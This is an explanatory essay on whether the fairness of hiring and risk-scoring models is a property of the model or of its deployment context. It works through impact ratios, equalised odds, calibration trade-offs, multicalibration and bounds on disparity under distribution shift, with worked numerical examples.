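# Is fairness a property of a model or of the context in which it is used?

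## Models, products and uses, and how bias in each is measured

Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software, tested its screening models for racial and gender bias against a standard US threshold before releasing them. Between 2018 and 2022, some 156 employers used the models to screen applicants for 1,746 positions. Pooled over all positions, the recommendations stayed within the threshold for every racial group. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined each position separately in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, about one in ten fell short of the threshold for Black applicants. When one company builds an AI system that many others use, results like these raise the question of whether fairness is a property of the model, which its maker can test once for everybody, or of each use.

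In this field, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people. Not every such difference is unfair. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) defines unfair outcomes as unequal treatment based on attributes that mark out a social group and are morally irrelevant to the task. By this definition, whether a difference is unfair depends partly on the task, which a company testing a system before selling it often does not know.

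A *model* is a trained system that turns an input into an output such as a score, a ranking or a text. A *product* is a model that a vendor packages with an interface, default settings and instructions, and sells to many customers. The *deployment context* is what the customer adds: the people it assesses, the prompts and settings it chooses, the decision it bases on the output, and the staff and procedures around that decision. A *product-level bias assessment* tests a model or product as a whole for bias, rather than one customer's use of it.

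### Who can see and change what

The supply chain starts with the developer of a general-purpose model, such as a company that trains a large language model and rents it to all kinds of businesses. The developer can inspect the training data and the model's internals, run any tests it likes, and retrain the model if it dislikes the results. But it cannot see whom the output will affect, because one business may use the model to rank nurses and another to summarise loan files.

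The product vendor knows more about the purpose than the model's developer does. Some vendors build on another company's model, but pymetrics was both developer and vendor because it trained its own. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes its method. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the outside auditors report that the company altered neither their methods nor their results. For each client, 50 to 100 of its strong performers played a set of twelve online games. The vendor trained a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample, then tested the model for bias on more than 10,000 earlier players, with each protected group in equal proportion. Those players were not the people who would later apply for the job. A difference between the people or data in a test and those the model is used on is called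 *distribution shift*, and a vendor testing before release can only guess at its size.

The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the product to make or inform decisions about people, sees the actual applicants and what becomes of those it hires. It also controls most of the context. A pymetrics client, for example, chose which employees served as examples of success, could have the cut-off scores adjusted, and decided whether the vendor could ask applicants for their race and sex. Some clients saw applicants sorted into two categories, others into three colours or five tiers. But a deployer can rarely open the model or retrain it, so it usually relies on someone else's test for bias.

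Job applicants see the least of how a hiring model is used. Bommasani and colleagues found that Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, and that 42 of its models were used for positions at more than one company. Someone could therefore apply to two employers, expecting two assessments, and receive the same score twice. Applicants can apply elsewhere, and they can state or withhold their race. About 60% of applicants in this data have no recorded race, which limits how well others can measure racial bias.

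### The measures, on one set of numbers

Suppose a screening tool estimates each applicant's chance of doing the job well as either 70% or 20%, and recommends everyone who scores 70%. A hundred people from group A and a hundred from group B apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 70%, recommended | 60 | 40 |
| of whom would do the job well | 42 | 28 |
| Scored 20%, not recommended | 40 | 60 |
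| of whom would do the job well | 8 | 12 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, here 60% for A and 40% for B. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For group B, it is 40/60, or 0.67. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate calls for scrutiny (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Group B's ratio is below this 0.8 threshold.

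A low ratio can come from chance, so analysts also test for statistical significance. They divide the difference between the two rates by the spread that chance alone would produce. With an overall selection rate of 0.5, this gives z = 0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 2.8, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The tool therefore has an *adverse impact*, meaning a shortfall that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. If only ten people from each group had applied, and the tool had recommended six and four, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be about 0.9, too low to rule out chance.

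Lawyers are more wary of the four-fifths rule than software firms are. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and that, as a crude screen, it flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the employment regulator's guidelines, which contain the rule, were unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. The regulator's agenda, according to the National Law Review, projected a final rescission in November 2026; the rule's arithmetic is useful even if the rule is rescinded.

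*Equalised odds* requires the tool to have the same true positive rate in both groups and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share it recommends of the people who would do the job well, and the false positive rate is the share it recommends of those who would not. In group A, the tool recommends 42 of the 50 people who would do well (84%) and 18 of the 50 who would not (36%). In group B, it recommends 28 of 40 (70%) and 12 of 60 (20%). The tool fails both requirements, and it recommends capable members of group B less often than equally capable members of group A.

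A tool is *calibrated* if, in each group, about 70% of the people who score 70% turn out well, and likewise for other scores. This tool is perfectly calibrated. Among people who score 70%, 42 of 60 in A and 28 of 40 in B turn out well, which is 70% in both groups. Among those who score 20%, 8 of 40 in A and 12 of 60 in B turn out well, which is 20% in both.

So a vendor could advertise this tool as equally accurate for both groups while a critic called it biased, and both would be telling the truth. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) recounts a similar dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica showed that error rates differed between groups, and Northpointe, which made the score, replied that accuracy was equal across them.

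Comparing selection rates requires only the model's recommendations and a record of each applicant's group, which a vendor can assemble before release. Checking equalised odds or full calibration also requires knowing who would have done the job well, and an employer never finds that out about the applicants it rejects.

Pooling results across employers can also hide disparities. Suppose a second employer uses the tool for another job and gets the reverse result, with the tool recommending 40 people from group A and 60 from group B. Each employer then has an impact ratio of 0.67, but against a different group. If the vendor pools the results, the tool has recommended 100 of 200 people in each group, a ratio of 1.0. The same effect appears in the pymetrics figures, though it is much smaller.

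### Kinds of harm and kinds of test

All of these measures count who gets something, so they suit harms of *allocation*, such as a refused job, a denied loan or a benefit cut off. Harms of *representation* need other measures. A language model that writes about engineers as men and nurses as women repeats a stereotype even if nobody loses a job. Truong and colleagues also count derogatory language and the erasure of a group as harms of this kind. One product can cause both kinds of harm. A tool that drafts summaries of job applications might describe women's work less positively, and a recruiter might then interview fewer women.

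Measures of bias also differ in what they test. An *intrinsic* measure tests associations inside a model, or in its raw predictions, apart from any task. For example, language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings, and a tester can check whether the embedding for "engineer" is closer to the one for "he" than to the one for "she". The tester can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two pronouns as the next word of a sentence. An *extrinsic* measure tests for unequal treatment in a task the model performs. In a *correspondence audit*, the classic extrinsic measure, the tester submits applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers.

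Many tests of generated text are hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. A tester may count how often masculine pronouns appear near "engineer" in a model's stories, or search its output for words from a list of slurs. Whether writing such stories counts as a task depends on whether anyone would use the model to do it. Truong and colleagues still concentrate on tests of generated text because they consider them more reliable than tests of embeddings or probabilities, and because outsiders can run them without access to the model's internals. Even an extrinsic test doesn't measure bias in an actual use. When a developer runs a correspondence audit with its own prompt and invented applicants, the model performs a task, but no employer is using it to hire.

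### Where fairness might reside

One view, which might be called the *built-in view*, treats fairness as a feature of the model, much like accuracy, that a good enough test can detect. Much of the technical literature rests on this view, according to Selbst and colleagues, who reject it. Researchers define fairness as a formula over inputs and outputs, then train a model to satisfy it; one well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" meant to fit around any classifier. Vendors speak in similar terms. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 18 vendors of hiring assessments and recorded the statements about bias on their websites. Pymetrics stated that its assessment "does not show bias against women or minority respondents", without mentioning any employer or job.

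There are reasons to hold this view besides wanting to sell models. All of a model's users share it, so a defect can affect thousands of decisions that no single customer could link together. Only the developer that trained the model can fix the defect in the model itself. Small deployers also have too few cases to run their own tests, as the example of ten applicants per group shows, while a vendor can assemble thousands. And a developer can compare candidate models before anyone is harmed. Raghavan and Kim want auditors to use the extra information available at that stage, though they warn that a statistical test can be gamed once it becomes a training target.

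If fairness is built into the model, a model that shows less bias than another in a product-level assessment should also treat people more equally in most of the places where customers use the two. Consistent rankings across employers, prompts and populations would support this view. Rankings that changed from site to site would be strong evidence against it, as would models that passed their tests and then, unaltered, produced adverse impact in particular jobs.

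The *in-use view* holds that the built-in view is wrong to look for fairness in the model itself. Selbst and colleagues call fairness and justice "properties of social and legal systems like employment and criminal justice". A model is one component of such a system. They argue that calling the component fair by itself is a category error, and they name five "traps" that result from it.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Its example is a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The vendor guarantees that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if a court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But a judge decides whom to detain, and judges follow such recommendations inconsistently. If the judge accepts the advice only some of the time, the effective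 cut-offs change and the guarantee weakens. If she overrides it more readily in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee may be meaningless.

The *portability trap* bears most directly on products. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning reinforces this by grouping problems by mathematical form, so that predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance are all "binary classification". But a fairness method depends on assumptions that may hold in one place and not in another. One method may assume that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, another that the groups are alike in the relevant respect and that the data distort this. Selbst and colleagues extend the point to two courts using the same tool for the same purpose, since local concerns about fairness can differ. They accept that techniques for adapting a model to new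 data offer some portability, but object that these treat context as only a change in the statistics of inputs and outcomes.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes three other traps. Formulas omit parts of what fairness means, such as the reasons and procedure behind a decision (the *formalism trap*). A new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it (the *ripple effect trap*). Sometimes the right answer is to build no tool (the *solutionism trap*). The formalism trap is also why mathematics alone cannot settle which measure to use, because the harm from an error depends on the use. In a résumé screen, a false positive gives the employer an extra interview to conduct, while a false negative can end an applicant's chances. In pretrial detention, a false positive keeps someone in jail.

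Truong and colleagues give a formal version of this dependence on context. Let *b* be the benefit a person receives, *s* the person's group, and *d* whatever can justify different treatment. An outcome is fair if, at every level of *d*, the distribution of *b* is the same for every *s*. If nothing counts as a justification, the condition requires equal selection rates. If *d* is whether the applicant would do the job well, and *b* is a recommendation, the condition becomes equalised odds. The same formula can be used in different contexts, but what belongs in *d* depends on the context. For example, a driving licence is a good reason to prefer one applicant for a delivery round, but not for a desk job.

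The 2019 paper makes a conceptual argument, illustrated with cases. It shows how a guarantee about a model can fail to hold in use, but does not measure how often guarantees fail or by how much. No experiment could refute part of the argument, since someone may insist that "fair" applies only to social systems whatever the data look like. The testable claim is that testing a model alone reveals little about how people will be treated in a given use. Large differences in treatment between sites running the same model would support this claim, especially if they exceeded the differences between models at a single site. If the same model behaved similarly nearly everywhere, treating fairness as a property of the model would be a harmless category error in practice, and a buyer could ignore it.

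On the *tendency view*, models have real dispositions to favour or disfavour groups, and contexts amplify, mute or reverse them. The tool in the table has such a disposition, since it gives group B fewer high scores. If an employer interviews everyone scoring 20% or more, all 200 applicants pass and the impact ratio is 1.0, which mutes the disposition without changing the model. An employer that interviews only those scoring 70% gets the full disparity. Reversing the disparity would take more than a different cutoff, for example a pool of applicants in which group B happens to score higher, or a recruiter who overcorrects. The pymetrics data broadly fit this view, because the vendor's many models turned down the same individuals more often than independent decisions would have, while adverse impact appeared in only some positions.

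The weakness of the tendency view is that it can explain any result as a tendency plus a context. It is useful only if someone can say beforehand which features of a context increase or reduce a disparity, so that measurements from a few settings can predict the disparity in an untested one whose cut-off, prompt and population are known. If such predictions succeed, a product-level assessment is worth having as one input among several. If contexts reverse a model's behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, the tendency view adds nothing to the in-use view, and each deployer has to measure disparities itself.

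## What can be proved about fairness that travels with a model

For most measures of fairness, a vendor cannot give a single proof that holds for every customer, because calculating a selection rate, an error rate or a calibration figure requires a population as well as a model, and most of these calculations also require a cut-off. A vendor can sometimes prove the narrower claim that a measure will stay the same, or change by no more than a stated amount, as long as certain facts hold about the new population.

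### One model, two populations, two cut-offs

Suppose a screening tool recommends 80% of the applicants who would do the job well and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds exactly. Call the applicants who would do the job well *qualified*, and let *p* be their share of a group. The group's selection rate is then

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

The vendor tests the tool on a sample in which half of each group is qualified. Both selection rates are 0.50, and the impact ratio is 1.0. An employer then uses the tool on an applicant pool in which 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. The selection rates are now 0.56 for group A and 0.38 for group B, and the impact ratio is 0.68, well under four-fifths. The tool still has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

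Recommendations are also no longer equally reliable for the two groups. In the vendor's test, 80% of the people recommended in each group were qualified. At the employer, the figures are 86% for group A and 63% for group B. So the error rates carried over to the new population, but the impact ratio and the reliability of a recommendation did not.

Changing the cut-off can do similar damage even when the people stay the same. Suppose scores in group A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores in group B follow the same distribution but with mean −0.2. An employer that accepts everyone above 0 takes 50% of A and 42% of B, a ratio of 0.84. One that accepts only those above 1.28 takes 10% of A and 6.9% of B, a ratio of 0.69. The ratio falls below 0.8 once an employer accepts fewer than about 36% of group A. But raising the cut-off from 0 to 1.28 also shrinks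 the difference between the two rates from 7.9 percentage points to 3.1, so a vendor could report the same change as an improvement or a failure, depending on whether it used differences or ratios.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify the tool with a single number, but less of one for the tendency view. If the vendor publishes both score distributions, a buyer can work out the ratio at any cut-off, provided the buyer's applicants score like the people in the test.

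### Calibration against equal error rates

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, outside two special cases, scores cannot satisfy three fairness conditions at once, so a vendor cannot protect itself by meeting them all. The first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group. The other two are that qualified people receive the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. These two extend the idea of equal error rates to scores that are not simply yes or no.

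The reasoning takes a few lines. Let *y* be the average score of a group's qualified members and *x* the average score of its unqualified members. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of qualified people, so the average score over the whole group is *p*:

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and therefore *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Equal treatment of the qualified and the unqualified requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Unless the groups have the same *base rate*, meaning the same share of qualified people, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs between them, and the equation can hold in both only if prediction is perfect (*y* = 1 and *x* = 0).

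In the earlier table of 200 applicants, the base rates were 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The calibrated tool gave qualified applicants an average score of 0.62 in group A and 0.55 in group B, and unqualified applicants an average of 0.38 and 0.30. Retraining could not close both gaps and keep the tool calibrated unless its predictions became perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

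Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the same conflict for yes-or-no classifications. Let PPV be the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. For any classifier,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the data she used on 6,150 Broward County defendants with COMPAS scores, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates and the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs at the cut-offs in dispute, so some imbalance in its error rates was unavoidable.

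Base rates depend on the population a model is used on. A vendor that tests a tool on a sample where all groups have equal base rates can truthfully report both calibration and equal error rates. Unless the tool is perfect, at least one will fail for any customer whose groups have different base rates. The screening tool with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, kept its error rates but lost its calibration.

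Whether calibration or equal error rates should give way is a separate question. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) argue in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rains in each city, yet both sunny days in the wetter city had an 80% forecast of rain, and its mayor could complain about lost tourism. But a defendant who would not have reoffended gets little comfort from knowing that the score that kept him in jail was calibrated. Chouldechova notes that a false positive may even be a benefit in some uses. For example, a tool used in US federal supervision directs efforts to reduce risk towards people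 who score high.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

Important decisions rarely depend on a single component. Suppose an employer screens résumés with one product and scores interviews with another, and each has an impact ratio of 0.85 against the same group. Both pass the four-fifths rule. If the results are independent and applicants must pass both stages, the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails the rule.

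Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied such combinations in general. They work mainly with *individual fairness*, the requirement that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. In one of their settings, a web page has room for only one advertisement. Suppose two visitors are equally suited to a job, and a recruiter bids for each with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the first visitor with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first is more likely to buy, and the seller wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first visitor then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, even though each advertiser has behaved fairly by the standard of its own task. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks on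 which people differ at all, there are fair bidders whose competition produces unfairness under any rule for breaking ties.

Repairs based on group statistics can miss part of the group here. If sellers of household goods bid high for new mothers, a recruiter may notice that its advertisement reaches too few women and raise its bids for all women. The advertisement then reaches men and women at equal rates because more women without young children see it, but the recruiter is still outbid for the new mothers.

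Fairness can also change when a person has several chances. In another example from the paper, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of a favourable decision, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two institutions that decide independently, and needs only one success, group B's success rate rises to 93.75% and group A's to 87.5%. If both institutions instead relied on one stored decision, much as some employers relied on one pymetrics score, the groups would stay equal at 75%, but applicants in both groups would lose their second chance.

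Some combinations do preserve fairness. The web page could pick one of the two advertisers at random before either considers the visitor, then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. Each advertiser remains fair, but the page shows fewer advertisements overall. An employer that fills a fixed number of places can shuffle the applicants before considering them in turn, so that people who heard about the job early from a friend gain no advantage. Components that seem unfair can even combine into a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately is not enough to safely judge the whole system fair or unfair.

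*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) extends the point to large language models, which developers and deployers commonly combine with other models. It adds that each use has its own population and requirements, and concludes that no general-purpose model can be fair across many contexts in the rigorous sense the older frameworks define. A model could fail that standard and still treat people tolerably in most uses.

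### Why no representation is fair for every task

Some researchers tried to guarantee fairness before any model is trained, by transforming the raw data about people into a new form, called a *representation*. Any classifier that any customer trained on it was meant to be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every later task.

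The proof for selection rates starts with any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, and any split of those people into two groups. One group must contain accepted people while the other contains rejected people. In an applicant pool made up half of those accepted people and half of those rejected people, the rule accepts everyone from the first group and no one from the second. A representation is safe from this construction only if every rule based on it must treat everybody alike, which makes it useless for selection.

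A second theorem avoids that extreme pool by keeping the applicants fixed and changing the task. Suppose the same people apply for a sales job and a technical job, and the representation carries enough information to identify the qualified applicants for each job perfectly. If the representation guarantees equalised odds for the sales job whatever rule a customer trains on it, the guarantee must hold even when a customer uses the perfect technical classifier to fill the sales job. Likewise, a guarantee for the technical job must hold when a customer uses the perfect sales classifier to fill it. Lechner and colleagues show that both guarantees can hold only if, for each job, the two groups contain equal shares of qualified people.

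These are worst-case results. The selection-rate proof shows that a bad pool exists but doesn't estimate how often an employer would meet one. The two-task theorem allows for a customer who is free to discriminate on purpose, and an employer that simply trains for accuracy is less of a threat. But Lechner and colleagues also explain that earlier researchers seemed to have succeeded because they designed their representations with access to the data on which they later measured fairness. A vendor rarely has that access, since loan applicants differ by lender, branch, date and the sum requested.

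Approximate guarantees are still possible for tasks unknown in advance, and *Fair Representation* (2021) offers them for several fairness measures. They become exact only when the measures don't conflict.

### Predictions that stay right in new populations

The strongest positive results start from calibration, because a more accurate model also tends to be better calibrated. But calibration by group is a weak condition on its own. For example, a lender could give every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would refuse the members who were likely to repay along with the rest.

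*Multicalibration*, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, closes much of this gap. It requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. The collection might contain every group that can be defined by a combination of four attributes, or by a small decision tree. The groups need not involve race or sex. An algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. It can start from an existing model and will not reduce that model's accuracy, as measured by squared error. The guarantee covers only groups large enough to appear in the data, and it is relative to the recorded outcomes. If supervisors have underrated the work of group B, a multicalibrated model will predict those ratings, and so its predictions will underrate the work too.

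This helps a model travel because a new population is often a different mixture of groups that the old one already contained. Suppose a tool scores every member of group B at 50%. Half of them hold a certificate and succeed 70% of the time, and the other half succeed 30% of the time. The tool is calibrated for group B in the vendor's test, but at an employer that attracts only certificate holders, it underrates every applicant from the group by 20 points. If the collection includes "members of B with a certificate", training will remove this error before release.

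Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) turned this into a theorem in *Universal adaptability*. For each kind of person, let *w* be their share of the new population divided by their share of the original one. The true average outcome in the new population equals the original population's average of *w* × outcome, and the model's forecast of it equals the original average of *w* × prediction. The error is therefore the original average of *w* × (outcome − prediction), which multicalibration keeps small for every weighting in its collection. The standard method, reweighting the original data, needs a new estimate of *w* for each population. A multicalibrated model does about as well in all of them without further training, using only the new people's features. Kim and colleagues call this *universal adaptability*.

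They tested it by training models on one US health survey to predict deaths over 15 years, then applying them to another survey with a different mix of people, where far fewer had died. The errors below are the predicted death rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points.

| Group | Actual death rate in new survey | Rate in original survey | Error of ordinary model | Error of multicalibrated model |
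|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 27.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7% | 37.3% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | 23.1% | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 18.4% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The multicalibrated model was closer to the true rate in each of these groups. For the youngest adults, though, its error was still large, at 1.8 points on a true rate of 2.2%, and reweighting did much better. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes the wider results as similar, with multicalibrated models matching reweighting and often beating it.

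One of the theorem's two main conditions is that the collection must contain weightings close to the real *w*. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues predicted who had voted in 2014 and artificially exaggerated the shift between two populations. A model whose collection came from decision trees made considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic curve, but small ones when the shift had the shape of a tree.

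The other condition, which matters more for hiring, is that people with the same features must have the same chance of a good outcome in both populations. If the mix of people changes but this condition holds, the change is called *covariate shift*. Two employers can easily break the condition. One may train its new staff while the other does not, the two jobs may share little besides a title, or the supervisors at one firm may give members of group B less help. Suppose that group B applicants who score 70% do well 70% of the time in the vendor's data but 50% of the time at a firm that denies them mentoring. The vendor could not have discovered this from its own data, however many groups it checked.

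The first worked example breaks the condition too. Qualified people looked the same in both places and only their number changed, so the chance that a recommended applicant was qualified rose from 80% to 86% in one group and fell from 80% to 63% in the other. Statisticians call this *label shift*. Equal error rates hold under label shift, while calibration holds under covariate shift if the collection of groups is rich enough. A vendor can't just assume that the shift will be the kind its guarantee requires. When base rates change, a model that predicts imperfectly will generally lose either equal error rates or calibration.

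*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses changes in what features mean, which it describes as especially common in tabular data because relevant variables are missing. A form of multicalibration can still protect against these changes, but its groups must be defined by features and outcomes together, and the collection of groups must include the actual ratio between the old and new populations. To know that ratio, a vendor would need outcomes from the customer's site or very good reasons for assuming what they will be.

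Even when all its conditions hold, the guarantee of universal adaptability covers only forecasts of average outcomes and does not limit disparities in selection. In the second worked example, an employer that accepted only the top tenth of group A would have an impact ratio of 0.69 even if the model predicted everyone's chances correctly.

### One predictor for many decisions

Customers differ in their purposes as well as their populations. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that estimates whether someone has an infectious disease. Missing a case is far more harmful if the person works in a nursing home than if they are going for a stroll. Developers normally account for such differences during training with a *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. A model trained with one set of penalties may work poorly for a customer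 who needs another.

An *omnipredictor* is a single model that can be used with a family of loss functions. Each customer chooses a simple formula to suit its own loss function and applies it to the model's predictions, without needing new data. The result must be nearly as good, by that loss function, as the best rule in some fixed comparison class. For example, an employer that considers losing a good applicant four times as bad as interviewing a poor one should interview everyone whose chance of success is above 20%. If a poor hire is four times as bad as a missed good one, the threshold is 80%.

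Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated model is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that meet mild technical conditions. So one model calibrated across many groups can serve many purposes. In a multi-group version, the guarantee holds within each subpopulation, and the loss function can differ between subpopulations. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reports a later result that also covers non-convex losses and requires less than full multicalibration.

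For a vendor that does not know its customers' purposes, this guarantee is close to ideal, but it has limits. The comparison class may contain no good rule, and then matching its best rule achieves little. The guarantee also covers only the population on which the vendor trained, and the definition in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) still averages the losses of the model and its rivals over a single distribution of people. Finally, each customer's loss adds up penalties person by person, while an impact ratio compares totals for whole groups, so a customer can minimise its loss perfectly and still produce adverse impact. Using the same omnipredictor, the employer with the 80% threshold would probably have a worse ratio than the one with the 20% threshold.

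### How far a disparity can grow

A vendor could also accept that the disparity will change and put a ceiling on it. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived such ceilings for the gap between two groups' selection rates. Under label shift, where qualified people look the same everywhere and only their share changes,

new gap ≤ old gap + the sum, over both groups, of (change in share qualified) × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

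In the first worked example, the old gap is 0. The share of qualified people changes by 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and the difference between the rates is 0.6, so the ceiling is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. The real gap, 0.56 − 0.38, is also 0.18. It reaches the ceiling because the two shares moved in opposite directions. If group B's share had risen to 70% instead, the real gap would have been 0.06, but the ceiling would still have been 0.18.

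This is awkward for vendors, because the better a tool separates qualified from unqualified people, the larger the multiplier, and the more its selection rates can diverge between groups when base rates change. A tool that picked people at random would select all groups at equal rates wherever it was used.

Under covariate shift, each group instead adds √(*β*(1 − *β*) × *V*) to the ceiling, where *β* is the group's selection rate in the vendor's test and *V* is the variance of the weights *w*. Suppose each kind of applicant is typically 20% more or less common than in the test, so that *V* = 0.04. If both groups have selection rates of 50%, the gap could grow by as much as 20 points. At 10%, it could grow by as much as 12 points, which is more than the selection rate, so the ceiling barely limits the impact ratio for a selective employer.

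Chen and colleagues tested their ceilings on US census records for about 1.6 million people, using models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 and comparing results for men and women. Changes within states between 2014 and 2018 resembled label shift, and the ceiling was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, for which the ceiling on selection gaps was useful only at some cut-offs. The method does not cover populations that differ in both ways at once, as real ones often do. It also requires a figure for how far the new population might differ, which the vendor cannot supply alone and the buyer may not know.

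### When equal performance misleads

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a standard test can mislead even without distribution shift, when the test data represent the target population perfectly. In this test, called a *disaggregated evaluation*, the tester computes accuracy or error rates separately for each group and treats a difference as evidence of unfairness.

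Suppose a model estimates everyone's chance of success exactly. Each person's chance is either 90% or 10% in group A, and either 60% or 40% in group B. If the model predicts success for everyone above 50%, it is right 90% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. The evaluation would show a large disparity, although no model could do better for group B with the same information. A vendor could remove the disparity and pass the evaluation by making the model less accurate for group A.

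Pfohl and colleagues work out which differences to expect by drawing *causal graphs*, diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. In some settings the features influence the outcome, as when training improves performance at work, while in others the outcome influences the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. Groups can differ at various points in each graph. The table gives the properties of the best possible model that does not use group membership as an input.

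| What differs between the groups | What is the same | Does a score mean the same in each group? | Are error rates equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Outcome, given the features | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome, given the features | Features | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Share of positive outcomes | Features, given the outcome | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Features, given the outcome | Share of positive outcomes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

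If the best model uses group membership, a score means the same thing in each group in all four cases, but equal error rates are never guaranteed. So a tester who finds unequal error rates has learned little until they know which row applies.

They recommend adding a controlled comparison, in which the tester reweights the whole population to match one group on some variable, such as the features or the score, and checks whether the performance gap disappears. If it does, the difference in that variable explains the gap. In their tests on census data, the interpretation of a gap depended on what was being predicted, even with the same survey and the same groups. Differences in features explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for predictions of income. They generally did not explain it for predictions of who had public health insurance, where knowing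 a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group.

If the groups differ only in their features, a very bad model that ignores group membership will pass the controlled comparison, just as the best possible model does. And if both the outcome and the group influenced who got into the data, no check on the sample will work without outside assumptions. This would happen if an employer dismissed struggling members of group B sooner than those in group A and kept data only on the employees who stayed.

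Pfohl and colleagues write that fairness is "not an inherent property of a model" and relate it to the effects of the policy that uses the model. They assume this from the start, so it should not count as a finding in favour of the in-use view. But their results do show that a tester needs to know about the population to interpret even an accurate measurement.

### What a vendor can promise

The vendor of the tool with error rates of 0.8 and 0.2 could guarantee that, wherever qualified and unqualified applicants resemble those in its test, the gap between two groups' selection rates will be 0.6 times the gap between their shares of qualified people. An employer that expects 60% of one group and 30% of the other to be qualified can then predict a gap of 0.18 before it screens anyone. The tendency view requires predictions of this kind. The buyer has to estimate those shares, since the vendor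 can supply only the 0.6.

The buyer can verify some of the conditions. It can run the model on its own applicants to measure the selection rates, which requires neither a theorem nor knowledge of outcomes. It can also compare its applicants' features with those of the vendor's sample. It cannot check beforehand whether the features mean the same thing in its jobs. Afterwards it will see outcomes only for the people it hired, and these can mislead. In the example, if the employer hires everyone the tool recommends, 86% of its recruits from group A and 63% of those from group B turn out well. A manager might conclude that the tool had recommended too many people from group B, even though its false positive and false negative rates were the same for both groups.

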